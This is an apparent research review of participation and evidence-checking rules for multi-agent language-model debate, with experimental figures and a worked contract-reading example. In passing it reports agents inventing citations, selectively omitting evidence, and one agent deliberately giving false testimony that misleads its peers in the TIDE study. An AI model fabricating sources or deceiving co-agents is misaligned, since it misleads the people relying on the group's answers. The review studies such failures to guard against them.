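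When the system debated all 2,407 pairs of statements, it improved 249 of the manager's labels and made 236 worse. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, it debated 332 pairs (14%), improving 84 labels and making 48 worse. By subtraction, debating the other 2,075 pairs improved 165 labels and made 188 worse. The manager was usually right when it was confident, but a debater assigned to the other side could still persuade the judge to reject a correct label.

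| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0% | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.571 |
| 0.60 | 12% | 0.583 |
| 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 |
| Always debate | 100% | 0.561 |

Macro F1 is an accuracy score that gives each of the three labels equal weight. Only 42 pairs had the label "attack", so getting a few of them right or wrong can change the score noticeably. Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself scored 0.578, and Baba and Chudziak didn't test whether the difference from 0.585 was significant. They also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same pairs that they report, which would inflate the result. When labels are weighted by how common they are, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash prompt with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.684, higher than selective debate's 0.672.

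The results are also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 more than tripled the number of debates and removed most of the gain, because the manager's scores cluster between those values. Another model would probably need a different threshold, so a designer should choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another.

Confidence by itself can also miss cases that need discussion. *iMAD* (2025) found that answers containing hedges, contradictions or shallow reasoning could still receive high confidence scores. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts a debate if the reasoning in the agents' first answers differs widely, or if there is a large gap between the confidence they state and the probability the model assigned to the answer.

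In tests of GPT-4-turbo, this rule skipped debate on 58% of yes-or-no reading questions and 43% of common-sense questions. Accuracy on the skipped questions was about 1.5 points lower than with debate. The main benefit was efficiency: on the reading questions, the system used 1.4 times as much text as a single agent, down from 3.7 times. However, if all the agents agree and honestly report that they are unsure, both signals are low and the system skips the debate, although these agents may be the ones most in need of more evidence.

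Disagreement between agents is only informative before they talk. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel's majority was wrong on 24 items before discussion, and 16 of those votes were split, so a designer could have sent them for checking. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 items and all of those votes were unanimous, so disagreement no longer flagged any of the errors.

Uninformed agents also distort this signal by disagreeing at random. In the contract group, A, B and C disagree on 48% of questions. If D and E answer by separate coin flips, the five agents disagree on 87%. On the additional 39% of questions, the three informed agents are unanimous and right 98.5% of the time, so a discussion can hardly improve their answer but gives D and E a chance to change it. A trigger that ignored D and E would avoid these discussions, but the software would have to be told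 which agents have the pages.

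## Limiting participation by evidence

If the software can check what agents write, it doesn't have to identify which ones have the pages. It can apply an evidence rule, which counts a statement only if a document or another checkable source supports it. D's guess then doesn't count, even if D is confident and has a good record on other questions.

### Checking one statement

Suppose D writes, "The contract forbids termination in the first year." A simple rule could handle this in four steps.

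1. The software asks D for the exact words of the clause.
2. It searches the current version of the contract for those words.
3. If it finds them, a separate model reads the whole clause and judges whether it supports D's statement.
4. If the statement passes, the other agents see it with the clause attached. If not, they see only a question, "Does any clause forbid termination in the first year?", and D's vote doesn't count.

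D has never seen the contract, so it must either say so or invent a quotation, which the search will not find. A, B and C can still answer the question. This keeps the useful part of D's message, that such a clause might exist, without implying that D has read one.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. If the contract says that the customer "may not terminate without 60 days' notice", C could quote only "may not terminate" and pass the search. The third step therefore has to use the whole clause.

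The check works best on opening statements, since D can later copy A's quotation. The software should therefore count each clause once, however many agents quote it.

### Changing beliefs only on evidence

Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, describes a more general system, PBRC. A program called a router keeps a public belief for each agent, which is a probability for every possible answer. Before the discussion, the designer fixes a list of rules that state which evidence permits which change of belief. In each round, the router takes the messages an agent has received and

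1. collects the evidence attached to them;
2. discards anything whose source it can't verify;
3. finds the highest-priority rule that the remaining evidence satisfies;
4. applies that rule to the agent's public belief and records the evidence that permitted the change;
5. makes a small fallback change if no rule applies.

In Alqithami's worked example, a valid piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an answer by four, and the fallback moves the belief a tenth of the way towards 50%. Suppose A's public belief in yes is 80%. If D says no and attaches no evidence, the belief falls to 77%. Ten such rounds would lower it from 80% to about 60%, leaving yes as A's leading answer. If B attaches a clause supporting yes after the first round, the belief rises from 77% to 93%.

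Alqithami proves that, with this kind of fallback, a round without valid evidence can neither change an agent's leading answer nor raise its confidence, however many peers agree. The same rule also makes mistakes harder to correct. If A had misread the clause and put 80% on no, one supporting quotation from B would bring A only to 50%. The guarantee covers only the public belief, not what the model would say in private.

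Nobody has evidence in KAIROS, a set of questions in which a model reads answers from peers of varying reliability. On 3,000 of these questions, GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time alone and 69.8% after reading its peers' answers and reflecting. PBRC blocked all 697 changes of answer, including 327 harmful and 249 beneficial ones, which returned accuracy to 72.4%, the same as if GPT-4o had ignored the discussion.

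In a second test, which included evidence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to decide whether the scientific literature supported a claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. Software retrieved up to 16 short passages for each of 200 claims. One model wrote three peer messages arguing against Qwen's first answer, whether or not that answer was right. A small model trained to compare passages with claims served as the checker. PBRC accepted Qwen's new answer only if the checker gave the same verdict and Qwen had cited the document behind that verdict. Otherwise, PBRC kept the first answer.

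| What the model saw | Rule for accepting its new answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | – | 49.0% |
| Passages | Accept all | 61.5% |
| Peer messages | Accept all | 23.5% |
| Passages and peer messages | Accept all | 33.5% |
| Passages and peer messages | Accept if it cites any retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Passages and peer messages | PBRC | 53.0% |
| Passages and peer messages | PBRC, but fall back on the answer given under peer pressure alone | 29.5% |

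PBRC prevented most of the damage from the peer messages. Its four-point lead over the model alone could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. Requiring only a citation screened out almost nothing. That rule accepted 196 of the 200 answers, 132 of them wrong, while PBRC accepted 51, 20 of them wrong.

The last row shows how much the fallback matters. Both versions of PBRC accepted the same 51 answers, but accuracy fell by more than 23 points when an answer shaped by peers replaced each rejected one. In the contract group, an agent whose new answer fails the check should therefore return to its private opening answer rather than the majority's answer.

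### Scoring arguments before they enter the debate

PBRC either accepts a change or rejects it. MACI, which Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, developed for pairs of agents, uses thresholds that rise during the debate. One control sets how good the evidence must be, and a separate control sets how contentious the agents should be. A round works as follows:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every answer and cites passages to support its arguments.
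2. Software scores the cited passages from their similarity in meaning to a reference for the task.
3. Judges from a different model family score each argument for evidence, logic and relevance.
4. A moderator keeps only the arguments that pass both thresholds, which start at 0.5 for the passages and 0.3 for the judges' score.
5. When the debate stops making progress, the moderator raises the thresholds and tells the agents to be less contentious.

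The debate ends when uncertainty and disagreement have both stopped falling and the evidence is good enough.

Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 medical cases that listed only symptoms, using GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. MACI's first diagnosis was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the best single model and 74.1% for a debate with fixed contentiousness. Without the evidence threshold, MACI's accuracy fell to 72.6%. Keeping contentiousness high throughout gave 73.9%, and keeping it low gave 71.8%. Removing the threshold or holding contentiousness constant therefore lost most or all of MACI's gain over the best single model.

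The evidence threshold also brought ratings closer to the center when the agents rated the political slant of 619 news articles from −2 to 2. Ratings ended an average of 0.12 from the center with the threshold and 0.29 without it, though a rating near the center isn't necessarily right.

Similarity in meaning is a weak test of support. A clause that permits termination and one that forbids it concern the same subject, so they would probably get similar scores, and the judges would have to notice the difference. The judges were fairly consistent, although they could still share a mistake. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and using a different main judge changed the winner in only two or three of 100 debates.

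*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also limits how many arguments enter the debate. The system labels names and relations in text. One agent might label "Amazon" as an organization and another as a person. Each agent then writes an argument in five parts: a claim, the words in the text that support it, why they support it, further backing and a possible objection. A separate model scores each argument from 0 to 1 on how well the text supports it, and only the two highest-scoring arguments enter the debate.

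The score sets each argument's starting confidence. Like Karge's voting rule, the system keeps counts for and against each argument, so a score of 0.8 might start as eight for and two against. The two agents then attack each other's evidence and reasoning. The scoring model compares each attack with the text it targets, and a stronger attack adds more to the count against that argument. The debate stops when one argument is very likely to be better or the confidence levels settle.

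Using GPT-3.5-Turbo, SMADE-IE scored an average of 57.3 out of 100 for labeling names, compared with 46.0 for the best earlier method. On relations, it scored 22.4, compared with 18.5. On one dataset, it used about 3,200 tokens (word fragments) per document, compared with 21,800 for an earlier multi-agent system. Much of the overall improvement comes from other parts of the system, such as calling only the agents whose labels are likely to apply. When Huang and colleagues removed just the debate, scores fell by 0.9 to 5.4 points on four datasets. That comparison doesn't show how much the two-argument limit contributed.

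Huang and colleagues warn that the scoring model's errors can carry over into the final confidence. The limit can also make an error permanent, since an argument ranked third never reaches the debate. SMADE-IE ranks one argument for each possible label, so on a yes-or-no question both sides would be heard. A designer who ranked all five agents' arguments together could admit two arguments for "no" and none for "yes". The contract group should therefore keep the best argument for each answer.

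### Choosing the next speaker

The rules so far wait for an agent to say something. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that decides who speaks next and what that agent should do. After each message, all agents report how likely they think each answer is. The software then measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and whether the last message repeated old information or added a useful fact. It also checks whether the group has become confident early on without much new evidence. The controller chooses among four moves:

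| Move | When the rule-based controller chooses it | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the leading answer | Confidence is high but recent evidence is weak | The agent furthest from the group's average belief |
| Clarify a disagreement | Disagreement is high | The agent furthest from the group's average belief |
| Seek a new fact | Messages are repetitive or uninformative | The agent that has spoken least |
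| Ask a quiet agent for its key facts | Otherwise | The agent that has spoken least |

Before making a move, the software tries all four moves from the same point in the discussion and scores the results. It keeps the controller's choice unless that choice scores worse than the best move by more than a set margin. Practice discussions determine the margin, so that the controller's choice falls within it with a known probability. The score combines measures such as disagreement and repetition, so this guarantee does not cover whether the group's answer is right. With five agents, trying all four moves takes at least 24 model calls per turn, since each move requires one message and five updated beliefs.

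Babu and colleagues tested the system on HiddenBench with 12 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Groups using the rule-based controller were right 83% of the time on average, compared with 26% for groups using ordinary round-robin discussion. Agents that received every fact but didn't talk were right 70% of the time. Removing the request to a quiet agent lowered accuracy most, while removing the request to clarify a disagreement had the smallest effect.

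Consilience and the other conditions may not have been tested on the same tasks. Every accuracy reported for Consilience is a multiple of 1/45, while those for the other conditions are multiples of 1/195. This suggests that Consilience was tested on 45 tasks and the other conditions on all 65, three times each. Even if round-robin discussion had failed on all of the other 20 tasks, it would have been right on less than 40% of the 45, so Consilience would still be ahead. But its 13-point lead over agents with all the facts could disappear if both were compared on the same tasks.

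Babu and colleagues also choose speakers on the assumption that the agent that has spoken least is the most likely to hold unshared evidence. This is reasonable in HiddenBench, where every agent holds some. In the contract group, D may be quiet because it has nothing to add. The controller would then keep asking D for a new fact, which could lead D to invent one. A designer could avoid this by letting the controller call only on agents whose recorded documents contain something the group hasn't heard.

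### Limiting what agents read

Another option is to let every agent speak but restrict whose messages each agent reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small program, DEAR, to do this. After each round, software measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. DEAR uses these similarities to select which peers' messages each agent sees next. A second program adjusts the randomness of each agent's next reply. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answers are right, while the language models stay unchanged.

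| Model | Tests | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question answering | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mathematics | 49.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Question answering | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Mathematics | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question answering | 72.0% | 78.7% |

With Qwen3-8B, DEAR used about a third as much text as ordinary debate. The choice of peers affected accuracy more than any other component of DEAR.

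But DEAR doesn't measure evidence. If D and E make the same guess for similar reasons, the similarity scores won't show that neither has the pages. The program receives a fixed label for each agent, so it might learn to hide an agent that is always uninformed. That would work no better than a track record if the pages went to different agents on each question.

When the designer knows which agents have the pages, a simpler reading rule is enough. D and E can read A, B and C, but A, B and C read only one another. This would prevent the loss of about eight points estimated earlier when informed agents defer to D and E.

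### Stopping an agent that seems likely to fail

A monitor can also judge the agent itself. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this in a two-agent detective game. One agent has a description of the culprit and the other can see the suspects. The first agent has to ask questions to identify the culprit, but it can accuse someone at any time, even if it knows almost nothing about the suspects. A wrong accusation ends the game for both agents.

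The monitor uses the probabilities the language model assigns when it names a suspect. If they are spread over many suspects, the model is uncertain. A simple statistical model uses this uncertainty and the turn number to predict whether the game will end in success. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the software restarts the game.

With one restart allowed per agent, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In another version, where all agents saw the suspects and each held a few facts about the culprit, the gains were 4.1, 7.0 and 4.5 points, respectively.

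This kind of monitor can catch an uncertain agent, but it might miss D if D guesses confidently. A restart gives the group another attempt but doesn't give D the pages. In the detective game, a second attempt can help because the other agent has the missing information. For the contract group, a warning from the monitor would be a good reason to run the evidence check on D's statement.

### How evidence checks fail

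Models often invent citations, but searching for the quoted words catches them. When Alqithami gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a claim and no passages, the model still listed citations in 120 of 200 answers. Some of the peer messages also referred to unnamed studies, although the prompt called for messages without evidence.

Irrelevant quotations are harder to reject because the checker, a fallible model, has to judge relevance. In Alqithami's test, the checker gave a verdict on 54% of claims, and only half of those verdicts were right. PBRC did somewhat better because it required the checker and the answering model to agree, and 61% of the answers it accepted were right.

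The table shows how the checker's accuracy would affect the contract group. A, B and C each quote the termination clause, and the checker judges whether the clause supports their reading. D and E have nothing to quote. Agents without an accepted quotation don't vote, and a coin flip breaks ties.

| Check | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, and D and E flip separate coins | 82.4% |
| The quotation must exist | 89.6% |
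| The clause must also support the reading; checker right 90% of the time | 97.5% |
| Same, with a checker right 70% of the time | 89.8% |
| Same, with a checker right 50% of the time | 77.5% |

A good checker excludes D and E and also catches misreadings by A, B and C. A checker that is right half the time does more harm than D and E, because it silences informed agents at random. If the checker's accuracy is below the break-even level of about 70%, the designer should check only that the quotation exists. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agents'. A checker that runs on the same model as A may misread the clause in the same way and approve A's error.

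Requiring more evidence doesn't always make the check safer. Alqithami simulated groups of 25 agents that mostly started out wrong. Five pieces of evidence spread through each group, and each piece had a 20% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. When agents could change their beliefs after one or three pieces pointed the same way, 91.5% ended up right, compared with only 51.1% when all five had to agree. If the five pieces were always right or wrong together, about 84% ended up right whatever the requirement.

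A quotation can also be genuine but no longer apply, for example if it comes from a superseded draft still in the archive. PBRC can require evidence to be recent and to concern the current question. In Alqithami's tests, it rejected every item with an expired date, the wrong context or altered text. These checks depend on someone having recorded the dates and contexts correctly.

Some sound statements can't be supported by a direct quotation. D may notice that the clause A quoted requires 60 days' notice and work out that there is still time to give it before the year ends. The software can let D cite A's quotation as a premise, so that the checker judges only the inference. The statement "no clause forbids termination" is harder to support, because no passage can show that a clause is missing. The checker would have to search the whole contract, or A would have to list the sections it had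 read.

Informed agents can also pass the check while leaving out important evidence. A might accurately quote the clause that permits termination but omit an exception two lines below. Reasoning models shared evidence selectively in tests by Mansuri and colleagues. Alqithami suggests requiring a search for opposing evidence but didn't test this. Attaching the documents automatically would prevent A from choosing what to share.

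Peers might influence which evidence an agent finds. In one version of Alqithami's test, the model read the peer messages before writing its search query. All 200 queries changed, and the retrieved documents overlapped only partly with the original ones. PBRC's accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.0%, but the effect could be larger when relevant documents are harder to find.

### Giving uninformed agents the evidence

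An evidence rule can keep D's guess out of the vote, but it doesn't give D any evidence to contribute. If D and E received the pages and read them as well as A, B and C do, a majority of five would be right 94.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% when D and E abstain. These figures assume that the agents make errors independently, and if all five misread the same clauses, adding D's and E's votes wouldn't improve the result.

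Alqithami's results also support giving agents the evidence. Passages alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 61.5%, which is more than PBRC achieved when the model also faced peer pressure. Retrieval roughly halved the failure rate in the tests by Pitre and colleagues. But even with the passages, accuracy dropped to 33.5% when the peer messages arrived. A designer should therefore give D and E the pages first, and keep an evidence check if the agents go on to discuss the question.

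Weaker models may perform worse when they receive all the evidence at once. In the tests by Babu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 36.9% of the time when it received every HiddenBench fact without discussion, and 73.3% when the facts emerged in a discussion run by the rule-based controller. That gap is too large for a difference in tasks to explain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 95.4% and 100%, so a strong model has less to gain from dividing the evidence.

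If the documents are too long or confidential to give to every agent, the group can ask for the specific page it needs. MACI ends its debates with a list of information that would help settle the answer. In a suspected case of dengue fever, for example, it recommended a blood count, an antigen test and a question about recent travel. Similarly, after D's statement is rejected, the contract group's software could search the contract for clauses on first-year termination and send D what it finds. D could then answer again as an informed agent.

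## Judging whether a participation rule helps

A participation rule that excludes every uninformed agent can still make a group less accurate if it also excludes an informed one. Suppose a rule stops D and E from voting but also excludes C, whose quotation failed the check. A and B are right together 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. With a coin flip to break ties, the group is right 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 80.0% of the time. Without the rule, it would be right 82.4% of the time if D and E guess independently, so the rule does harm in that case. If they share a guess, it would be right 75.2% of the time, so the rule helps.

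### Letting in guesses and silencing evidence

The table shows the contract group's accuracy for different combinations of voters.

| Informed agents voting | No uninformed votes | One uninformed vote | Two, separate coin flips | Two, one shared coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

With D and E excluded, silencing one informed agent lowers accuracy by 9.6 points, more than the 7.2 points lost by letting D back in. Silencing a second informed agent doesn't lower accuracy further, because two voters who break ties with a coin flip are no more accurate than one.

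Most rules make mistakes on some questions and not on others. If a rule always excludes D and E but silences each informed agent with probability $s$, the group's accuracy is

$$0.8 + 0.096\,(1-s)^3 - 0.3\,s^3$$

with a coin flip if nobody may vote. The rule beats having no rule as long as $s$ is below about 30% if D and E guess independently, or about 57% if they share a guess. These limits assume that the rule silences informed agents whether or not they are right. A good evidence checker does better, because it mostly silences them when they have misread the clause.

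The harm from silencing an agent also depends on who else has its evidence. A, B and C all have the termination clause, so the group can still use it if one of them is silent. In a hidden profile task, an agent may be the only one with a necessary piece of evidence, so silencing it can make the question unanswerable.

### An acceptance test

To find out whether a rule helps, a designer can run five set-ups on the same questions with known answers:

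1. the group with the rule;
2. the same group without the rule;
3. a plain vote on private answers, with no discussion;
4. the best single answer, which a judge model picks from the private answers;
5. isolated self-correction, in which each agent revises its answer alone before the vote.

All five methods should use about the same amount of text. Discussion uses more text than one round of private answers, so the simpler methods can make up the difference by sampling each agent several times. The plain vote also needs two versions, one with all five agents and one with only the agents whose records contain the pages. Without D and E, a plain vote in the contract group is right 89.6% of the time, so a rule that scores lower after a long discussion isn't worth using.

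If each agent holds only part of the evidence, methods without discussion can't combine the parts, so a fairer comparison is a single agent with all the documents, as in HiddenBench's full-profile condition.

The software that extracts final answers must also work the same way in every set-up. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and a plain vote 67.0%. When agents had to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Debate's apparent advantage had come from the software misreading correct answers.

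For each question, the designer should record whether the group was right and which agents the rule admitted. This gives two error rates: the share of uninformed agents' answers that the rule admitted and the share of informed agents' answers that it excluded.

These rates are often easier to measure than a change in the group's accuracy. If D and E guess independently, a rule that excludes only them would, over 200 questions, correct about 19 of the group's wrong answers and make about 5 right answers wrong. That net gain of 14 is about three standard errors. But the rule that also excludes C differs from no rule by only 2.4 percentage points, and that difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1,400 questions. Measuring how often a rule silences informed agents takes fewer questions, because 100 questions give 300 decisions about them. If the rule silences the agent in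 a third of those decisions, chosen at random, the standard error of that rate is under three percentage points.

The gain from discussion needs a similar breakdown. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide it into three parts:

$$\text{gain over a plain vote} = h\,r + u\,n - v\,d$$

Here $h$ is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and discussion corrects a share $r$ of these. No agent starts with the right answer on a share $u$ of questions, and discussion reaches it on a share $n$ of these. The vote is already right on a share $v$ of questions, and discussion makes the answer wrong on a share $d$ of these.

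In the contract group with independent guesses, $h$ is 17.4%, $u$ is 0.2% and $v$ is 82.4%. A discussion that recovered 30% of the missed answers would gain 5.2 points, but spoiling 6.3% of the answers that were already right would cancel the gain.

The designer should fix the pass mark before seeing the results. Wang, Xie and colleagues do something similar in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, for a system that decides after each round whether to act on the group's answer or refer it to a person. The user declares in advance how often the system may act wrongly (its error budget) and how reliable an answer must be. After each round, the system uses earlier discussions with known answers to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the current answer's chance of being right, and it acts only if this estimate is above the required reliability.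 On the datasets where the system acted, it used 9% to 12% of its error budget. It handled up to 84% of cases without a person, and up to 96% of the answers it acted on were right. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how well earlier discussions represent new ones, and the method includes checks that can show when these assumptions fail.

### How discussion compares with simpler methods

In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, five copies of one model answered questions from seven datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B, a plain vote averaged 76.9% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Most of the improvement over a single agent therefore came from counting several answers. The vote also used much less text than the debates.

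With Qwen, the vote's average lead over the best debate came entirely from the two mathematics tests, and debate was level or slightly ahead on the other five. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with either method on four tests. Giving the Qwen agents different professional roles put debate ahead on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%.

When debate beats a plain vote, the gain could come from the peers or from a second attempt, because only debate lets agents reconsider. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two causes. Ten copies of a model answered difficult questions and then revised their answers twice. They revised after reading their peers' reasoning, after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, or without reading anything new. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote.

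| Model and test | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed subjects | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mixed subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed subjects | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

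Revising alone beat debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as much text. In five of the six rows, agents did better after seeing reasoning about unrelated problems than after seeing their peers' work on the problem they were solving. The unrelated reasoning was coherent, so it may have taught the agents useful methods.

These experiments used small models in groups of ten, with one revision prompt and no assigned roles. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave a similar result on the mathematics questions, scoring 58.6% with debate and 63.0% when revising alone. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, which included more recent models, reading peers' reasoning did not change the group's accuracy. The evidence that debate is worse than self-correction is therefore weaker than the evidence that it takes more computation.

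*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. Its choice won 82.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a structured debate in which a separate agent defended each draft. Ranking the drafts won 3.2% of the time, and scoring them won 0.6%. The debate used about 15,900 tokens per question, and the baseline used 6,400.

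However, GPT-4o also judged which method had won, so it was often judging its own choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts only 68% of the time. Every method also chose its final answer from the same five drafts, and no agent could revise its answer after learning something. The study is stronger evidence for trying a capable judge than it is against deliberation in general.

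A judge also needs some way to tell which answer is more likely to be right. In the contract group, a judge that picked an agent at random and used its answer would be right 68% of the time, and one that could recognize and pick an informed agent would be right 80%. To beat the informed agents' vote, which is right 89.6% of the time, a judge would have to read the contract itself.

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence in favor of debate. With similar computing budgets, a debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 separate answers. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. But most of the Qwen gain came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the average gain was about 0.8 points.

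Another control suggests that the exchange itself can help. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, at different points in the debates. It was right 76.5% of the time on the opening answers and 78.5% of the time on the third-round answers. The agents in these groups were slightly altered versions of one model, which made their opening answers more varied.

These comparisons show that a designer shouldn't assume discussion is worthwhile. But no agent had documents that the others lacked, so the comparisons can't show how much discussion would help a group that needs to pool evidence.

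### Why discussion alone may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with the counting model of debate that Zhu and colleagues later extended with confidence scores. In this model, each agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count. The agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs, then adds one to the matching count for every answer it hears, including its own.

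Suppose an agent has $k$ counts in total and belief $p$ in the right answer. It hears $m$ answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is $\bar p$. Its expected belief after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{k\,p + m\,\bar p}{k+m}$$

If $\bar p = p$, this equals $p$. For example, suppose an agent with eight of its ten counts on the right answer receives five answers from agents like itself. On average, four are right, so its expected belief is 12/15, still 80%. If all five are right, its belief rises to 87%, and if fewer than four are right, it falls. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

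The condition $\bar p = p$ holds if the agents are identical and all hear one another. It fails in the contract group. Suppose A, B and C each start with eight of ten counts on the right answer, while D and E each start with five of ten, so the average belief is 68%. After one round, A's expected belief falls from 80% to 76%, and D's rises from 50% to 56%.

The discussion makes D better and A worse, but these changes cancel out across the group, so its average stays at 68%. This follows from another result by Choi and colleagues for mixed groups whose members all hear one another and have the same total counts.

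The group's vote can still get worse. In the same model, a vote of all five agents is right 82.4% of the time before the discussion and 80.5% after one round. If D and E may talk but not vote, the vote after the round is right 84.8% of the time. If they neither talk nor vote until A, B and C have voted, it is right 89.6% of the time. Blocking only their votes therefore gives just under half the gain of keeping them out of the discussion as well.

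The model's main limitation is that its agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. The model also describes identical agents best, and it doesn't always fit Choi and colleagues' data. The average accuracy of individual Qwen agents barely changed over five rounds on most tests, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, where deliberation looks more harmful than neutral.

Discussion can raise expected accuracy if agents have some way to favor the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the model, and finds that expected belief in the right answer rises if training makes the critique point towards that answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents both the martingale result and a theorem under which debate can beat a majority vote. In that theorem, a response strongly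 consistent with the truth makes the next round more accurate than it would be without such a response. The theorem doesn't contradict the martingale result, because the two make different assumptions about what agents learn from a message.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can favor the truth in this way. They showed an agent correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. With both models and on both tests, the correct explanation made the agent favor the right answer more. In a separate test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Conformity could partly explain that increase, but it is a less likely explanation for the result with the answers removed. Agent A can offer this kind of evidence by quoting the clause, while D can offer only a plausible-sounding argument.

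A participation rule helps by giving more influence to the agents most likely to be right. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) derives when this beats giving every agent a fixed weight. The gain from relying on more competent agents must exceed the loss from averaging fewer different opinions. Excluding D and E raises the average competence of the remaining voters, but excluding C does not, because C is as competent as A and B. Excluding C also removes a vote that could have corrected their errors.

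### Removing witnesses and adding observers

Uninformed agents might still be useful if they make a group more cautious. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Truth Is Distributed* with TIDE, a set of 120 stories in which characters move an object between containers. Five agents each know only what one character saw. None can be sure where the object ended up, but their combined observations are enough to locate it. Agents can name a location or answer "unknown".

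In the truthful condition, every agent reports honestly. In the deceptive condition, one of the two agents who saw the last move falsely reports that the object is in its previous location. Yan and colleagues ran both conditions with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, and counted the votes of the other four agents. At least three of the four chose the right location in 72.5% of truthful runs but 14.2% of deceptive ones. A majority chose the false location in 4.4% of truthful runs and 43.3% of deceptive ones.

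Excluding an agent after it has spoken may come too late. In further tests with GPT-5.5, when the key witness left without testifying, the other four agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). They could do so because another agent had also seen the last move. When the witness gave false testimony and then left before the discussion, the rate was about 31%, and the remaining agents continued to repeat and adopt the false account.

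Yan and colleagues then extended the deceptive condition with three observers that had no first-hand evidence. In one version, the observers read the finished discussion and voted without speaking. The counts below appear to come from the 120 GPT-5.5 runs.

| Group | Votes needed | Majorities for the truth | Majorities for the false location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest participants | 3 of 4 | 31 | 51 |
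| Three silent observers | 2 of 3 | 32 | 18 |

The observers were much less likely to agree on the false location, even though they needed a smaller share of the votes to reach agreement, but they were no better at finding the truth. When they also spoke after each round, majorities for the false location fell by 90% overall, but majorities for the truth fell too. The observers cited both the true and the false testimony about as often as the participants did, but rarely endorsed either. They made the group more uncertain and didn't help it tell which witness was lying.

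The higher vote threshold may also explain part of the fall in the combined group. Yan and colleagues required three votes when they counted only the four participants, and four of seven when they also counted the three observers. If all three observers answer "unknown", the participants must be unanimous to reach that threshold.

A designer can get this kind of caution without observers by raising the number of votes required. If the contract group answers only when A, B and C agree, it answers 52% of questions and is right on 98.5% of those. Compared with a majority vote of the three, requiring unanimity avoids 9.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and refers 48 questions to a person. The unanimity rule is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than five times as much as a referral.

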